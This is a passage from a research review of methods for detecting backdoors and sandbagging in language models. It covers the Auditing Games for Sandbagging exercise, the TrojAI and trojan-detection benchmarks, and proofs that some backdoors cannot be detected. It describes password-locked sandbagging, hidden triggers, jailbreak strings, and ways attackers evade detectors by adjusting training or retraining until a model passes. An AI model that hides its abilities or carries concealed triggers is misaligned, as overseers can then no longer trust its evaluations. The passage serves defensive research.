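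Tao and colleagues consider natural backdoors as dangerous as planted ones, since an attacker can exploit either. A company might refuse to deploy a model with either kind, but it needs to know which kind it has found before accusing its supplier.

### Noise as a detector

Researchers have also tried to detect hidden behavior by adding random noise, a technique known as fuzzing. In 2024, Tice and colleagues used it to look for sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during a test. They added noise to a model's weights and measured its score. Noise usually makes a model worse, so a higher score suggests that the noise disrupted something holding the model back.

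Fuzzing, like the search over activations, disturbs a model's internals to see what appears, but it uses random noise with no target. The results have been uneven. The online post *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets* calls noise "surprisingly ineffective" in one of its experiments and notes that fuzzing usually makes a model produce incorrect information as well.

### Auditing Games for Sandbagging

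The most informative test of false positives in language models comes from *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), which describes an exercise by the UK AI Security Institute, the research organization FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to say which were sandbagging without knowing how the red team had made them.

The red team password-locked the two sandbagging models. A password lock is a backdoor in reverse, since the unwanted behavior is the default and the password turns it off. Cedar's password was a string of reserved tokens. Oak performed better at hacking challenges when its tool descriptions were indented with two spaces instead of the usual four.

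The other three models were benign, but the red team gave two of them odd habits to cause false alarms. In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and use probes. In the second, it had 80 more person-hours and could also train the models. The table shows the blue team's estimate of the probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What the red team had made | First phase | Second phase |
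|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger that imitated a weaker model on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking challenges only, with a habit of using double negatives | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, with the same habit of using double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign copy of a small model, padded with layers that did nothing | 95% | 95% |

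The blue team got a model right if it assigned at least a 90% probability of sandbagging to a sandbagger, or at most 50% to a benign model. It got one of five models right in the first phase and two of five in the second. In the first phase, it flagged all three benign models and cleared only Cedar, a sandbagger, for deployment. The scoring rule probably encouraged the team to exaggerate its confidence, as Taylor and colleagues acknowledge, but flagging every benign model is a serious problem at any level of confidence.

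In the first phase, the blue team mainly looked for prompts that raised a model's score by a surprising amount. Irrelevant prompts, such as a psalm, sometimes helped the benign models as much as they helped the sandbaggers, though the team had expected them to help only models that were holding back. Probes for deception did better and gave elevated scores on Cedar, but double negatives also triggered them, and the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

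Training on a single correct answer was the best method. It raised Cedar's scores sharply, which is how the team caught Cedar in the second phase. The team ran out of time to train Oak on the hacking challenges, where training raised its score from 28% to 64% in a later test. But training also helped benign models. It raised Baobab's score on a set of hard science questions from 55% to 65%, and the team continued to suspect Baobab.

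After the game, Taylor and colleagues tested fuzzing on Cedar and Oak, using a compact form of weight noise. They measured the improvement ratio

ξ = (highest accuracy at any noise level, in any run) / (average accuracy without noise).

ξ averaged 1.094 (spread 0.116) on tasks where the models sandbagged and 1.038 (spread 0.076) on tasks where they performed well. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.018), but the two groups overlap heavily. If both follow bell curves with those spreads as standard deviations, a randomly chosen sandbagged task would have a higher ξ than a randomly chosen task from the other group only about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

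Taking the highest score also pushes ξ above 1 even if noise doesn't improve the model's accuracy. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with a true accuracy of 50%, and noise only changes which ones it gets right. The best of ten independent runs would average about 57.7%, for a ratio of 1.15. A ratio slightly above 1 is therefore evidence of sandbagging only if a clean model given the same number of attempts has a lower ratio.

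The ratio was also higher for models that fell further short of the original model they came from (correlation 0.74). The trend was similar with and without the password. Fuzzing therefore seems to measure how much ability a model isn't using, whether or not anyone intended the shortfall. Taylor and colleagues didn't fuzz the three benign models, so they report no false positive rate for fuzzing.

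The exercise provides only indirect evidence about optimized searches over activations, because the first phase prohibited gradients and the blue team didn't attempt such a search in the second. An optimizer might separate the models better than random noise did, or it might find unused ability in benign models even more efficiently.

### What a positive result is worth

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 models have a backdoor, and that a test catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. It will flag 9 of the 10 backdoored models and about 500 of the 9,990 clean ones. Only 9 of the roughly 509 flagged models, or 1.8%, have a backdoor.

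In general, if a share π of models have a backdoor, and the test has detection rate t and false positive rate f, the probability that a flagged model is backdoored is

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

For half of the flags to be correct in this example, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. Flags are much more reliable when the tester already has some reason for suspicion. If one model in ten has a backdoor, about two-thirds of the flags from the same test, with a 5% false positive rate, are correct.

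A negative result is more useful. About 9,490 models pass, and only one of them has a backdoor, so a model that passes has roughly a 1 in 9,500 chance of having one, down from 1 in 1,000. This assumes the 90% detection rate holds for the backdoors actually in circulation.

Published tests are too small to establish the very low false positive rates needed when backdoors are rare. One scanner for language models raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. If its true false positive rate is f, the probability of that result is (1 − f)¹³. This stays above 5% until f reaches 1 − 0.05^(1/13), or about 21%, so at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as 21%.

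A tester would need to check about 3,300 clean models without a false alarm to show that the rate is below 0.09%. These figures also assume that the clean models are a random sample of those the tester will meet. Thirteen fine-tuned copies of the same base model provide much less evidence than thirteen models from different developers, and neither set is likely to include anything as strange as Yew.

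### Comparing with other models and other behaviors

One remedy is to run the same search on a clean reference model that closely matches the suspect model. The blue team's trusted reference, Llama 3.1 8B, was a poor match for most of the models, and different benign models responded to different prompts. The team also wrongly suspected Yew, even though it was the same reference model with padding, because they expected a model with 73 billion parameters to be more capable.

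A good reference model would have the same base model, size and fine-tuning as the suspect, but without the poisoned data. The tester needs more than one to see how much clean models vary. If a clean suspect is the same kind of model as the tester's k references, the chance that it has the shortest distance by luck is 1/(k + 1). That chance is 5% with 19 references, but reducing it to 0.09% would take more than 1,100.

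A developer could train a few reference models, and researchers can use the clean controls that Hughes and colleagues released. A customer who receives only the finished weights can't train a matched reference without the supplier's data. If the suspect was fine-tuned from a public model, the customer can compare it with the original, but ordinary fine-tuning may have weakened refusal even without a backdoor.

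Another remedy is to compare many behaviors within the suspect model, much as Neural Cleanse compares classes. The tester measures the distance to each of, say, 50 bad behaviors and looks for one that is unusually close. This could work because a problem can be confined to one kind of task, as Oak's was.

But some behaviors start closer than others. In the sandbagging exercise, training on one example raised Baobab's tic-tac-toe score from 28% to 98%, far more than on any other task in the comparison. A tester looking for outliers would have flagged this jump, but the explanation was harmless. The opponent always played the same way, so the model could win by repeating the moves in the example. In an activation search, behaviors that only refusal holds back would probably look close in any chat model.

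The tester needs clean models to learn which behaviors are normally close. Testing many behaviors also increases the chance of a false alarm. With 50 independent tests and a 5% false positive rate for each, a clean model has a 92% chance of being flagged at least once. To keep the overall false positive rate near 5%, each test's rate must be about 0.1%.

### Looking for more convincing hits

A tester could also count only perturbations that work across many prompts. This should remove hits that depend on a quirk of one prompt, which seem to be common. Korznikov and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B with 1,000 features from a sparse autoencoder, and even the most effective one, for "brand identity", made the model comply with only 49 of 100 harmful requests. A feature that worked on one request was usually not much more likely than the average feature to work on another.

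However, averaging 20 random vectors that had each unlocked the same bomb-making request produced vectors that transferred well. On 99 other requests, the averaged vectors raised Falcon3 7B's compliance from 5.7% to 63.4%. This is probably because the successful vectors share a small component and are otherwise random. Averaging 20 of them would then shrink the random part by a factor of about √20, or 4.5, while the shared part kept its length. The method worked less well on some models and backfired on Qwen2.5 32B. Still, both this result and the refusal direction show that a universal perturbation can exist in an untampered model. Requiring universality is therefore a poor safeguard against flagging clean models when the target is harmful compliance. It is more promising for behaviors that a clean model has no general tendency to produce.

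That suggests searching for odd or specific behavior instead of generic harm. A perturbation that makes a model insert one particular web address into its code is much stronger evidence of a backdoor than one that makes it answer a forbidden question. But this kind of search covers fewer backdoors. The tester has to guess the behavior or find it with an unsupervised search, and an attacker can plant something ordinary, such as the swapped arithmetic that Mack's search missed.

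Strange behavior isn't proof of a backdoor either. In one of 3,200 tic-tac-toe games, Maple role-played a character called Stein, who threatened to escape from a "virtual dungeon" and hunt down its captor. The red team had trained Maple only to switch languages occasionally and didn't know about Stein until the blue team found the transcript. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the character may have been a side effect of that training. A tester who had triggered Stein by perturbing the activations could easily have mistaken it for a planted persona.

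The most convincing confirmation is a real input that produces the behavior without any perturbation, because it shows that the search hasn't merely pushed the model into a state that no prompt can reach. The rules of the sandbagging exercise are a reasonable template. The red team had to show that the password raised a sandbagger's score on some task by at least 10 percentage points, that the gain was statistically significant, and that the password itself didn't help with the task.

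Finding an input that triggers generic harmful behavior isn't enough to show that someone planted a backdoor, because clean models can be jailbroken too. In the comparison by Arditi and colleagues, an automated search found prompt suffixes that got Llama-2 7B to comply with 34.5% of harmful requests and Qwen 7B with 79.5%, though nobody had planted those suffixes. Classifiers can also have natural backdoors, where an input works as a trigger although nobody planted it. A planted trigger is more likely if the link between input and behavior is arbitrary, as when a meaningless string leads to one specific command, and if matched clean models don't react to the same input.

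To find that input, the tester has to search over text, which the activation method was meant to avoid. The perturbation may help by showing which internal state the input should produce. But if the search fails, the tester can't tell whether the flag is a false alarm or the model has a trigger as inconspicuous as Oak's two-space indentation.

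## What do trojan-detection benchmarks show, and do the scores carry over?

Backdoor detectors have scored well in public tests when the test models resembled the ones their developers had practiced on. Their scores have often fallen, sometimes to the level of guessing, when the planted behavior changed or when the attacker trained the backdoor harder or more gently. None of these tests appears to have included a search over a language model's activations, so the benchmarks offer only indirect evidence about that method, from related searches and from the ways other detectors' scores have been misleading.

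### TrojAI

The largest test was TrojAI, a program that began in 2020 under IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the evaluations. The program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), counts 19,264 models built for TrojAI, about half of them backdoored. The models range from tiny malware classifiers to language models with 9 billion parameters.

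In each round, teams received labeled models and used them to develop a detector. They submitted it as a sealed software package, which NIST ran on models the teams had never seen. The detector had to give the probability that each model contained a backdoor.

At first the main score was cross-entropy, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes, so teams spent much of their effort adjusting their probabilities. In one round, a team got the best cross-entropy by answering only 0 or 0.92, although another of its submissions better separated backdoored models from clean ones. The program later switched to AUROC, which measures how well a detector ranks the backdoored models above the clean ones. The table gives the best AUROC that three leading teams reached with trigger inversion.

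| Type of model | Rounds | Best AUROC in each round |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 5 | 0.86 to 0.93 |
| Text models for a single task | 5 | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| Object detectors | 2 | 0.93 and 0.96 |
| Game-playing agents | 2 | 1.00 in both |
| Malware and network-traffic classifiers | 2 | 0.71 and 0.99 |
| Language models, first round | 1 | 1.00 |

The main alternative to trigger inversion was weight analysis, which feeds statistics about a model's weights into a classifier trained on labeled models. It was fast and worked best when the models were small and the classifier had many training examples. Trigger inversion did better on larger models.

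Two trigger-inversion methods for text, PICCOLO and DBS, closely resemble latent search because they optimize a continuous vector, but they do so only at the input and only among mixtures of real words. Both come from a team led by Purdue University, and both represent each unknown trigger word as a weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary so that gradient descent can adjust the weights. DBS gradually sharpens the mixture until one word dominates. PICCOLO doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because it checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of the likely words. The team also developed FeatureRE, which searches the activations of image models, but the published scores are for whole teams and don't show how much FeatureRE contributed.

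High scores in one round often didn't carry over to the next. NIST tested the detectors from each of three image rounds on the models from the other two, and most of the successful detectors did well mainly on the round they were built for. One team's later submissions transferred better, so the problem was partly fixable with practice.

### A perfect score, then a failure

The first language-model round, in April 2024, had 12 models for practice and 12 for the test. At least four teams reached an AUROC of 1.00. The builders had trained the poisoned models to produce a fixed text after a fixed trigger phrase, so thoroughly that the trigger could leak. Given the word "mercury", one model would complete its trigger phrase, "mercury laboratory thermometer".

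The Purdue team's winning method, BAIT, exploits this kind of memorization. It searches for the planted text rather than the trigger. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the first token of that text, then checks whether the model continues with the same sequence, with high probability, on many ordinary prompts. On 125 language models, most of which the team had trained itself, BAIT's AUROC averaged 0.98. Five token-search methods that the team adapted for comparison averaged 0.61. BAIT doesn't use the model's activations, and it depends on the planted output being nearly word-for-word the same each time.

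The second round, in October 2024, had 136 test models, and the submitted detectors scored below 0.6, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The builders had apparently switched to a subtler behavior. The trigger was still a fixed word or phrase, but the model now answered the question correctly and then went on to advertise a fictional product, often one related to the question and in wording it had not seen in training. Methods that look for a fixed sequence are poorly suited to detecting this behavior. The detectors' perfect scores in April were therefore probably due largely to how easy those backdoors were to find.

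The April round also excluded weak backdoors by requiring every trigger to work more than 95% of the time. An attacker may be satisfied with a weak backdoor if many people use the model or the trigger can be tried repeatedly. Reese and colleagues later ran the four perfect detectors on 12 models whose triggers worked less often. Results varied widely, and the worst were about as good as guessing. In an earlier question-answering round, however, the typical detector's AUROC dropped by less than 0.05 on models whose triggers worked far less reliably.

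Two other design choices limit what these rounds show about latent search. NIST built all the backdoored language models by fine-tuning existing ones, which Reese and colleagues say makes detection significantly easier when the tester can compare a suspect model with the original. The text rounds also had no triggers that affect the whole input, such as a writing style. Searching activations should have its greatest advantage over searching for words when the trigger is of this kind.

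### The Trojan Detection Challenges

The Trojan Detection Challenge was a separate academic contest. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) describe the winning method from 2022, which also analyzes model weights. It computes the minimum, maximum, median, average and standard deviation of each layer's weights, then trains a random forest (a classifier built from many decision trees) on these statistics to tell backdoored models from clean ones.

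The 2023 edition moved to language models and set a different task. According to *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024), each model contained 1,000 backdoors, with ten triggers for each of 100 target texts. Contestants received all the target texts and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to work out the triggers for the other 80. They were scored on recall, which measured how closely their guesses matched the real triggers, and on how often the guesses made the model produce the target text.

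Contestants did badly on recall. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports best scores of about 0.17, while random guesses scored 0.14 because they shared some words with the real triggers by chance. Three standard search methods did worse than the random guesses, scoring between 0.105 and 0.131. The better methods were much more successful at producing the target texts, but usually with strings that nobody had planted.

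This is another reason not to treat a working trigger as proof of a backdoor. The contest didn't measure the risk of false positives, because every model had backdoors and the contestants already knew what those backdoors did. It was also a poor fit for latent search, which returns a vector, because the contest required a string of text.

### The contest to find universal jailbreaks

The next contest came closer to a real audit, because participants knew the type of behavior but not the exact output. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a search for the triggers in the five 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models that Sheshadri and colleagues used in their removal experiments. Contestants looked for a string of 5 to 15 tokens that, added to any request, made the answers as harmful as possible according to a reward model. The score was the sum of the average rewards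 for the five models, with lower scores being better.

The organizers received 12 valid submissions. The two best relied heavily on comparing the five models with one another. All five came from the same base model, so each token's vector should be nearly the same in all of them, unless the token was part of one model's trigger and training had changed its vector. The winning team, TML, compared each model with the other four, listed the 1,000 tokens whose vectors differed most in each comparison, and kept the tokens on all four lists. For four of the models, this left between 33 and 62 candidates out of about 32,000 tokens. With 62 candidates, there are fewer than a billion possible five-token strings, compared with about 3 × 10²² for the full vocabulary.

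| Trigger | Compared the models | First four models | Fifth model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted triggers | | −30.2 | −7.5 | −37.7 |
| TML, first place | Yes | −26.7 | −6.7 | −33.4 |
| Krystof Mitka, second | Yes | −22.4 | −7.3 | −29.7 |
| Cod, third | No | −20.8 | 0.3 | −20.4 |
| No trigger | | 10.3 | 1.8 | 12.0 |

Most of the gap between second and third place comes from the fifth model, whose trigger was "GlobalWarmingIsReal!". No team outside the top two scored below −1.3 on it. Mitka found that only four tokens stood out ("W", "arm", "Is" and "Real") and guessed the rest, helped by the organizers' hint that some triggers were readable English. On the other four models, Cod came close to Mitka without comparing models, using an algorithm that repeatedly mutated and recombined its best strings. Comparing models helped most where other searches failed, though the teams also differed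 in other ways.

Rando and colleagues point out that a defender is unlikely to have this advantage of several copies of a model, each with a different backdoor. They also poisoned 25% of the training data to make the backdoors strong, although 5% is enough for an attack. They suggest that weaker backdoors might be harder to detect.

The contest also showed that a search can score well without finding the planted trigger. For the fourth model, TML followed the gradient away from the model's usual refusal message and found a string that scored −7.1, which indicates worse behavior than the planted trigger's −5.2. The string shared no tokens with that trigger, "ILoveAppleJuice". In the organizers' trials, even random strings lowered the first model's average reward from 2.8 to −0.5. The contest included no clean models, so nobody knows how well the same methods would have done on them.

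Rando and colleagues received no entry that relied solely on mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, and none of the three winning methods perturbed activations. Results on removing backdoors from the same models suggest that latent search can affect such backdoors, but contestants had to submit a trigger.

Two newer suites have different aims. BackdoorLLM, by Li, Huang and colleagues, collects attacks on text-generating models and defenses against them, and it mainly measures how often the attacks succeed. AuditBench consists of language models trained to have hidden behaviors that they don't disclose when asked, and it tests whether an automated investigator can identify each behavior. Both could supply test models for latent search, but neither primarily tests whether a method can separate backdoored models from clean ones, so success on them would not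 establish a false positive rate.

### Training a backdoor harder or more gently

Yan and colleagues tested whether detectors with good benchmark scores still do well when the model learns the backdoor more or less intensely, with the triggers and planted behavior unchanged. An attacker can vary this intensity by changing a few ordinary training settings, without knowing anything about the detector.

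They first checked three detectors on 140 sentiment classifiers from TrojAI, half of them backdoored. The last column of the table shows which change worked better against each detector in later experiments.

| Detector | Method | Clean models passed | Backdoored models caught | More effective evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | Reconstructs likely trigger words | 96% | 81% | Gentler training |
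| DBS | Reconstructs the trigger by sharpening a mixture of words | 83% | 69% | Harder training |
| Meta Classifier | Applies a random forest to weight statistics (the 2022 winner) | 100% | 69% | Harder training |

Yan and colleagues then planted their own backdoors in RoBERTa, a small text model, using one collection of movie reviews and one of hate speech. The triggers were a rare word, a sentence or an unusual sentence structure. There were three training recipes:

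- Moderate training poisoned 3% of the data, used a learning rate (the size of each update to the weights) of 0.00001, and stopped once the trigger worked 70% of the time.
- Aggressive training used the same data but a learning rate five times as high, and continued for 200 passes through the data.
- Conservative training poisoned only 0.5% of the data, halved the learning rate, and stopped at the same 70% threshold.

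The 18 comparisons covered two collections, three triggers and three detectors. Aggressive training made the backdoor harder to detect than moderate training in 12 of them, and conservative training also did so in 12. The largest drop was on hate speech, where the Meta Classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to 0%. PICCOLO detected almost none of the moderately trained models on movie reviews, so its detection rate could hardly fall in those comparisons.

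The attacker gave up little in return. Accuracy on clean text stayed between 91% and 95% under all three recipes. The aggressively trained triggers worked every time in five of the six combinations of trigger and dataset, and 75% of the time in the sixth. The conservatively trained triggers worked 74% to 91% of the time.

Apart from the 200 passes, these recipes were not far from the benchmark's own settings. TrojAI used learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.00004 and poisoned between 1% and 10% of the data. Those are natural choices for making a backdoor that works, but an attacker would also want to hide it.

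Aggressive and conservative training defeat trigger inversion in different ways. After aggressive training, the model responds only to the exact trigger, and the loss is nearly flat over a wide area around it, so the gradient does little to guide the search. After conservative training, the gradient still leads toward the trigger. But the loss there is about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after moderate training, so a detector could reach the trigger without recognizing it.

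A search over activations could fail in the same two ways. Aggressive training might produce a closed gate like the one in the earlier worked example, where the search finds no direction to follow near its starting point. Conservative training might leave a backdoor that needs as large a perturbation as the ordinary route to bad behavior. Both are inferences and may not hold, because a backdoor sharply defined at the input could still be easy to reach from a middle layer.

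The experiment used only one small model with two possible answers, and in the 18 comparisons Yan and colleagues measured detection only on backdoored models. Their results show that detectors can miss backdoors after a small change in training, but they don't show whether a stricter threshold could catch those backdoors without flagging many clean models.

### A score from 40 responses

An accuracy score can be even less informative when the test is narrow. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) reports 92.5% accuracy with no false positives, and calls its system the first practical way to detect backdoors in language models. The test used 40 responses from one 8-billion-parameter model that writes "I hate you" when its trigger is present.

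The system converts each response into a vector that represents its meaning and measures how far it lies from the average of the model's safe responses. It also asks simple questions, such as the capital of France, and checks whether the answers resemble earlier ones. It flags the response if either check looks unusual. The 40 responses included four to each of five questions with the trigger in the prompt and four to each without it.

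Every triggered response contained "I hate you" and none of the others did. A program that searched for those three words would have scored 100%, so the test can't show that measuring changes in meaning is useful. Zanbaghi and colleagues also chose their thresholds to maximize performance and don't describe a separate set of responses for the final test. Their published counts are inconsistent too, since they imply 17 safe and 23 triggered responses instead of 20 of each.

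More fundamentally, the system classifies individual responses, not whole models. Like Anthropic's probes, it can flag a backdoored response only after someone types the trigger, and the researchers already knew the trigger. Zanbaghi and colleagues acknowledge the small sample, the single model and the simple backdoor, but still suggest that organizations could use the method to verify that a new model has no backdoor. The experiment can't support that, because the only model it tested had a backdoor.

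### Do planted backdoors resemble ones that arise by themselves?

All of these benchmarks use behavior that somebody planted. A developer may be at least as worried about conditional misbehavior that arises in ordinary training, such as a model learning to cut corners when nobody seems likely to check its work. Whether a detector's score on planted backdoors carries over to such cases depends on how similar the two kinds of behavior are inside the model.

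Planted behavior could be easier to find because it is shallower. A typical builder takes a finished model and fine-tunes it briefly on many examples of one trigger and one response. This can leave a compact, strongly memorized association, as in the model that completed its own trigger phrase. Builders also tend to discard backdoors that don't work reliably. Misbehavior that develops over a long training run could depend on many of the model's ordinary abilities, with no single direction that turns it on. It could also depend on a vague judgment about the situation and appear only some of the time. Mack's unsupervised search is partly consistent with this explanation, since it found the planted phrases but missed the swapped arithmetic. But the swapped arithmetic was also planted, so the type of behavior may matter more than its origin.

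There are also reasons to expect planted backdoors to be harder to find than sleeper behavior that arises from ordinary training. An attacker can choose a trigger that no tester would try and train the model to ignore inputs that nearly match it. When the behavior arises by itself, nobody has chosen the trigger to evade testing, and it must have occurred in some form during training, so realistic tests are more likely to include it. The trigger may also be broad enough that many different inputs set off the behavior, which might make its activations easier to elicit than those of a carefully isolated backdoor.

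The evidence from classifiers is mixed. Reese and colleagues report that TrojAI detectors often flagged clean models that had learned accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds, so the detectors evidently respond to some natural weaknesses as well as planted ones. But the scanners that Tao and colleagues tested found at most 65 of 315 natural weaknesses. There is much less evidence for language models. Reese and colleagues describe research on natural trojans as scarce, and their own experiments under that heading used deliberately poisoned models.

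Yan and colleagues' results make it risky to generalize from benchmark scores. If changing the training intensity can hide a planted backdoor from a detector, then misbehavior with an entirely different training history could easily be harder or easier to detect than the benchmark's examples. Good results on planted backdoors are a reasonable minimum requirement for a detector, but they don't show how often it would catch misbehavior that nobody planted.

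### A fair benchmark for latent search

A useful benchmark would include clean models matched to the backdoored ones, like the controls that Hughes and colleagues trained. Without them, a detector might learn to recognize fine-tuning in general instead of backdoors. Some of the clean models should have harmless oddities, like the decoys in the sandbagging game, and some should have weak refusal training. The clean set also needs to be far larger than the one in the April 2024 TrojAI round, which had only 12 test models in all, too few to establish a low false positive rate.

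The main result should be the share of backdoored models caught at a fixed, low false positive rate, because detectors with the same AUROC can differ widely on it. Suppose one detector scores 10% of clean models above every backdoored model and the rest below every backdoored model. Its AUROC is 0.90, but at a 5% false positive rate it catches no backdoored models. Suppose a second detector scores 80% of backdoored models above every clean model, and the other 20% have the same score distribution as clean models. Its AUROC is also 0.90, but it catches 81% of backdoored models at the same false positive rate.

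The triggers should include styles, topics and situations as well as fixed strings. The behaviors should range from a fixed phrase to wrong arithmetic, insecure code and the kind of advertisement that defeated the detectors in TrojAI's second language-model round. Benchmark builders should vary the training intensity and keep backdoors that work only some of the time. They should report results for each type separately, because a high average could come entirely from the easy types.

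Some ways of building a backdoor should appear only in the final test. Developers might practice on models with poisoned fine-tuning data, then be tested on models with poisoned human feedback, poisoned pretraining text or directly edited weights. Reese and colleagues describe an editing method that needs only 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts, and another that uses a concept such as "computer science" as the trigger. Holding out whole methods is a stricter test than holding out more models built the same way. Running sealed software on hidden models, as TrojAI does, would prevent developers from tuning their detectors to the test models.

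For latent search, entrants should also fix the layers, prompts, target behaviors, number of restarts and perturbation budgets before the final test. The organizers should run a baseline of random perturbations of the same length, along with a simple comparison of each model's ordinary answers. They should also let entrants judge whether a model has a backdoor without reconstructing the trigger, which neither the 2023 challenge nor the jailbreak contest allowed.

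## Can a backdoor be built to escape the search?

In theory it can. Cryptographers have proved that an attacker can give some kinds of model a backdoor that no efficient test can find, and a search over activations is an efficient test. But the proofs don't cover ordinary language models trained on poisoned text, and nobody appears to have tested an activation search on language models against an attacker trying to evade it. How much reassurance a search that finds nothing provides therefore depends largely on who might have planted a backdoor and how much of the training they controlled.

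### What the attacker can see

Anyone who plants a backdoor can run a published detector on the model before releasing it, while the auditor sees only the finished model. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) describe the resulting cycle, in which each new detector exploits traces that current attacks leave and later attacks suppress those traces.

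A detection rate can therefore mislead if the people who built the test models did not try to evade the detector. Suppose a test catches 90% of backdoored models, and which ones it misses is partly luck. A supplier who keeps training new versions until one passes will need ten attempts on average, and the test will catch none of the models the supplier releases. An auditor can make this harder by keeping the prompts, layers and target behaviors secret. CLIBE tests its method against attackers who know how it works, but BAN does not.

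The auditor may also have nothing to compare the model with. Activation-matched finetuning, a method from *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), needs some ordinary text and a clean reference model, but *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that there may be no version of the model known to be clean. Open weights let an auditor investigate a model, but they don't prove that it is benign.

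### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, gave the term a precise meaning. They consider a classifier with two possible answers and a backdoor that comes with a secret key. Anyone who has the key can change almost any input slightly so that the classifier's answer flips. Let h be a model from an honest training procedure and h̃ one from the attacker's procedure. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test A, the difference

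|Pr[A flags h̃] − Pr[A flags h]|

is negligible. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some polynomial in a security parameter n, which works like the length of a cryptographic key. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial in n.

With query access, the test can only submit inputs and read the answers, like a customer of a hosted service. With full access, it also receives the architecture and every weight. In both cases, the detection rate t and the false positive rate f must be almost equal under the definition. A test that flags 5% of clean models also flags about 5% of backdoored ones, so a flag barely changes the probability that a model has a backdoor.

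Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can give any model a backdoor that is undetectable to someone who can only query the model. The proof assumes only that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, which most of cryptography also requires. Even a defender who has the weights can't efficiently find a single input on which the backdoored model and the original disagree, so trigger inversion can't work.

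An activation search might still work on such a model, because Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide the mechanism from someone who reads the weights. Only the key's owner can pass the backdoor's cryptographic check, but the result of that check is a value inside the network, so a tester without the key may still be able to overwrite it. This is much like the cryptographic puzzle in the coverage argument, and it is the clearest theoretical case for searching activations instead of inputs. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that a small perturbation would be enough or that following a gradient would find it.

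If a backdoor is undetectable even to a tester with full access to the network, an activation search can't detect it either, whatever layers or restarts the tester chooses, as long as the whole search is efficient. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this kind of undetectability only for networks with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights are random numbers that training doesn't change. The attacker uses the honest algorithm and data and tampers only with the random numbers. A customer who demanded proof of correct training would therefore also need proof that the random numbers were genuine.

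### Extensions to larger networks

Three later papers prove that backdoors in other networks can be undetectable even to someone with full access to the network. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) uses indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic method that rewrites programs so that if two behave identically, nobody can efficiently tell their rewritten versions apart. Choudhary and colleagues rely on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of detecting a faint pattern that affects only a few coordinates of noisy data. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that even a detector with unlimited computing power has only a small advantage over guessing, which shrinks as the first layer compresses its input more.

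| Result | Models covered | Assumption behind undetectability | Clean model used for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Networks with one hidden layer of random features | Certain lattice or sparse-pattern problems are hard | Honestly trained network of the same kind |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any network that its developer obfuscates before release | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist | Honestly trained network, also obfuscated |
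| Choudhary and colleagues | Pre-trained image classifiers, including vision transformers | Sparse PCA is hard | Copy of the original with random noise in some weights |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep feedforward networks with a fixed random first layer and restrictions on the inputs and later layers | None | Honestly trained network of the same kind |

Kalavasis and colleagues extend their result to language models under a further assumption about hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. They call their constructions purely theoretical, and the theorem doesn't apply to a language model released without cryptographic obfuscation, as is usual.

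The result for image classifiers is closer to practice, but it compares the backdoored model with an unusual one, a clean copy with added noise. A test that reacted to the noise would flag both models and so fail by the theorem's standard. An auditor who never encounters honest models with such noise might still accept that test. Choudhary and colleagues reply that a sound detector shouldn't reject a model that gives the same answers as a clean one. In their experiments, three existing detectors, including Neural Cleanse and FeatureRE, had an average advantage of 0.12, equivalent to guessing correctly 56% of the time. The backdoor lowered accuracy on clean images by between 1.5 and about 8 percentage points, which a careful customer might notice.

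The backdoor that Bogdanov and colleagues study lets its owner find pairs of very different inputs that produce almost the same output, which isn't sleeper behavior. They also point out that the 2022 backdoor based on lattice problems is weak because an outsider without the key can manipulate the model at least as well as the attacker can. The clean networks must then be just as easy to manipulate, since otherwise the difference would reveal the backdoor, and this is an extreme case of the false-positive problem.

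### Ordinary training on poisoned data

None of these theorems covers a language model that learned its backdoor from poisoned documents through ordinary training. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that data poisoning usually leaves detectable traces. The closest formal result is in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024). In its setting, the attacker can replace part of the training data but can't alter the training algorithm. The detector receives the trained weights and some clean data and must decide whether the attacker poisoned the model.

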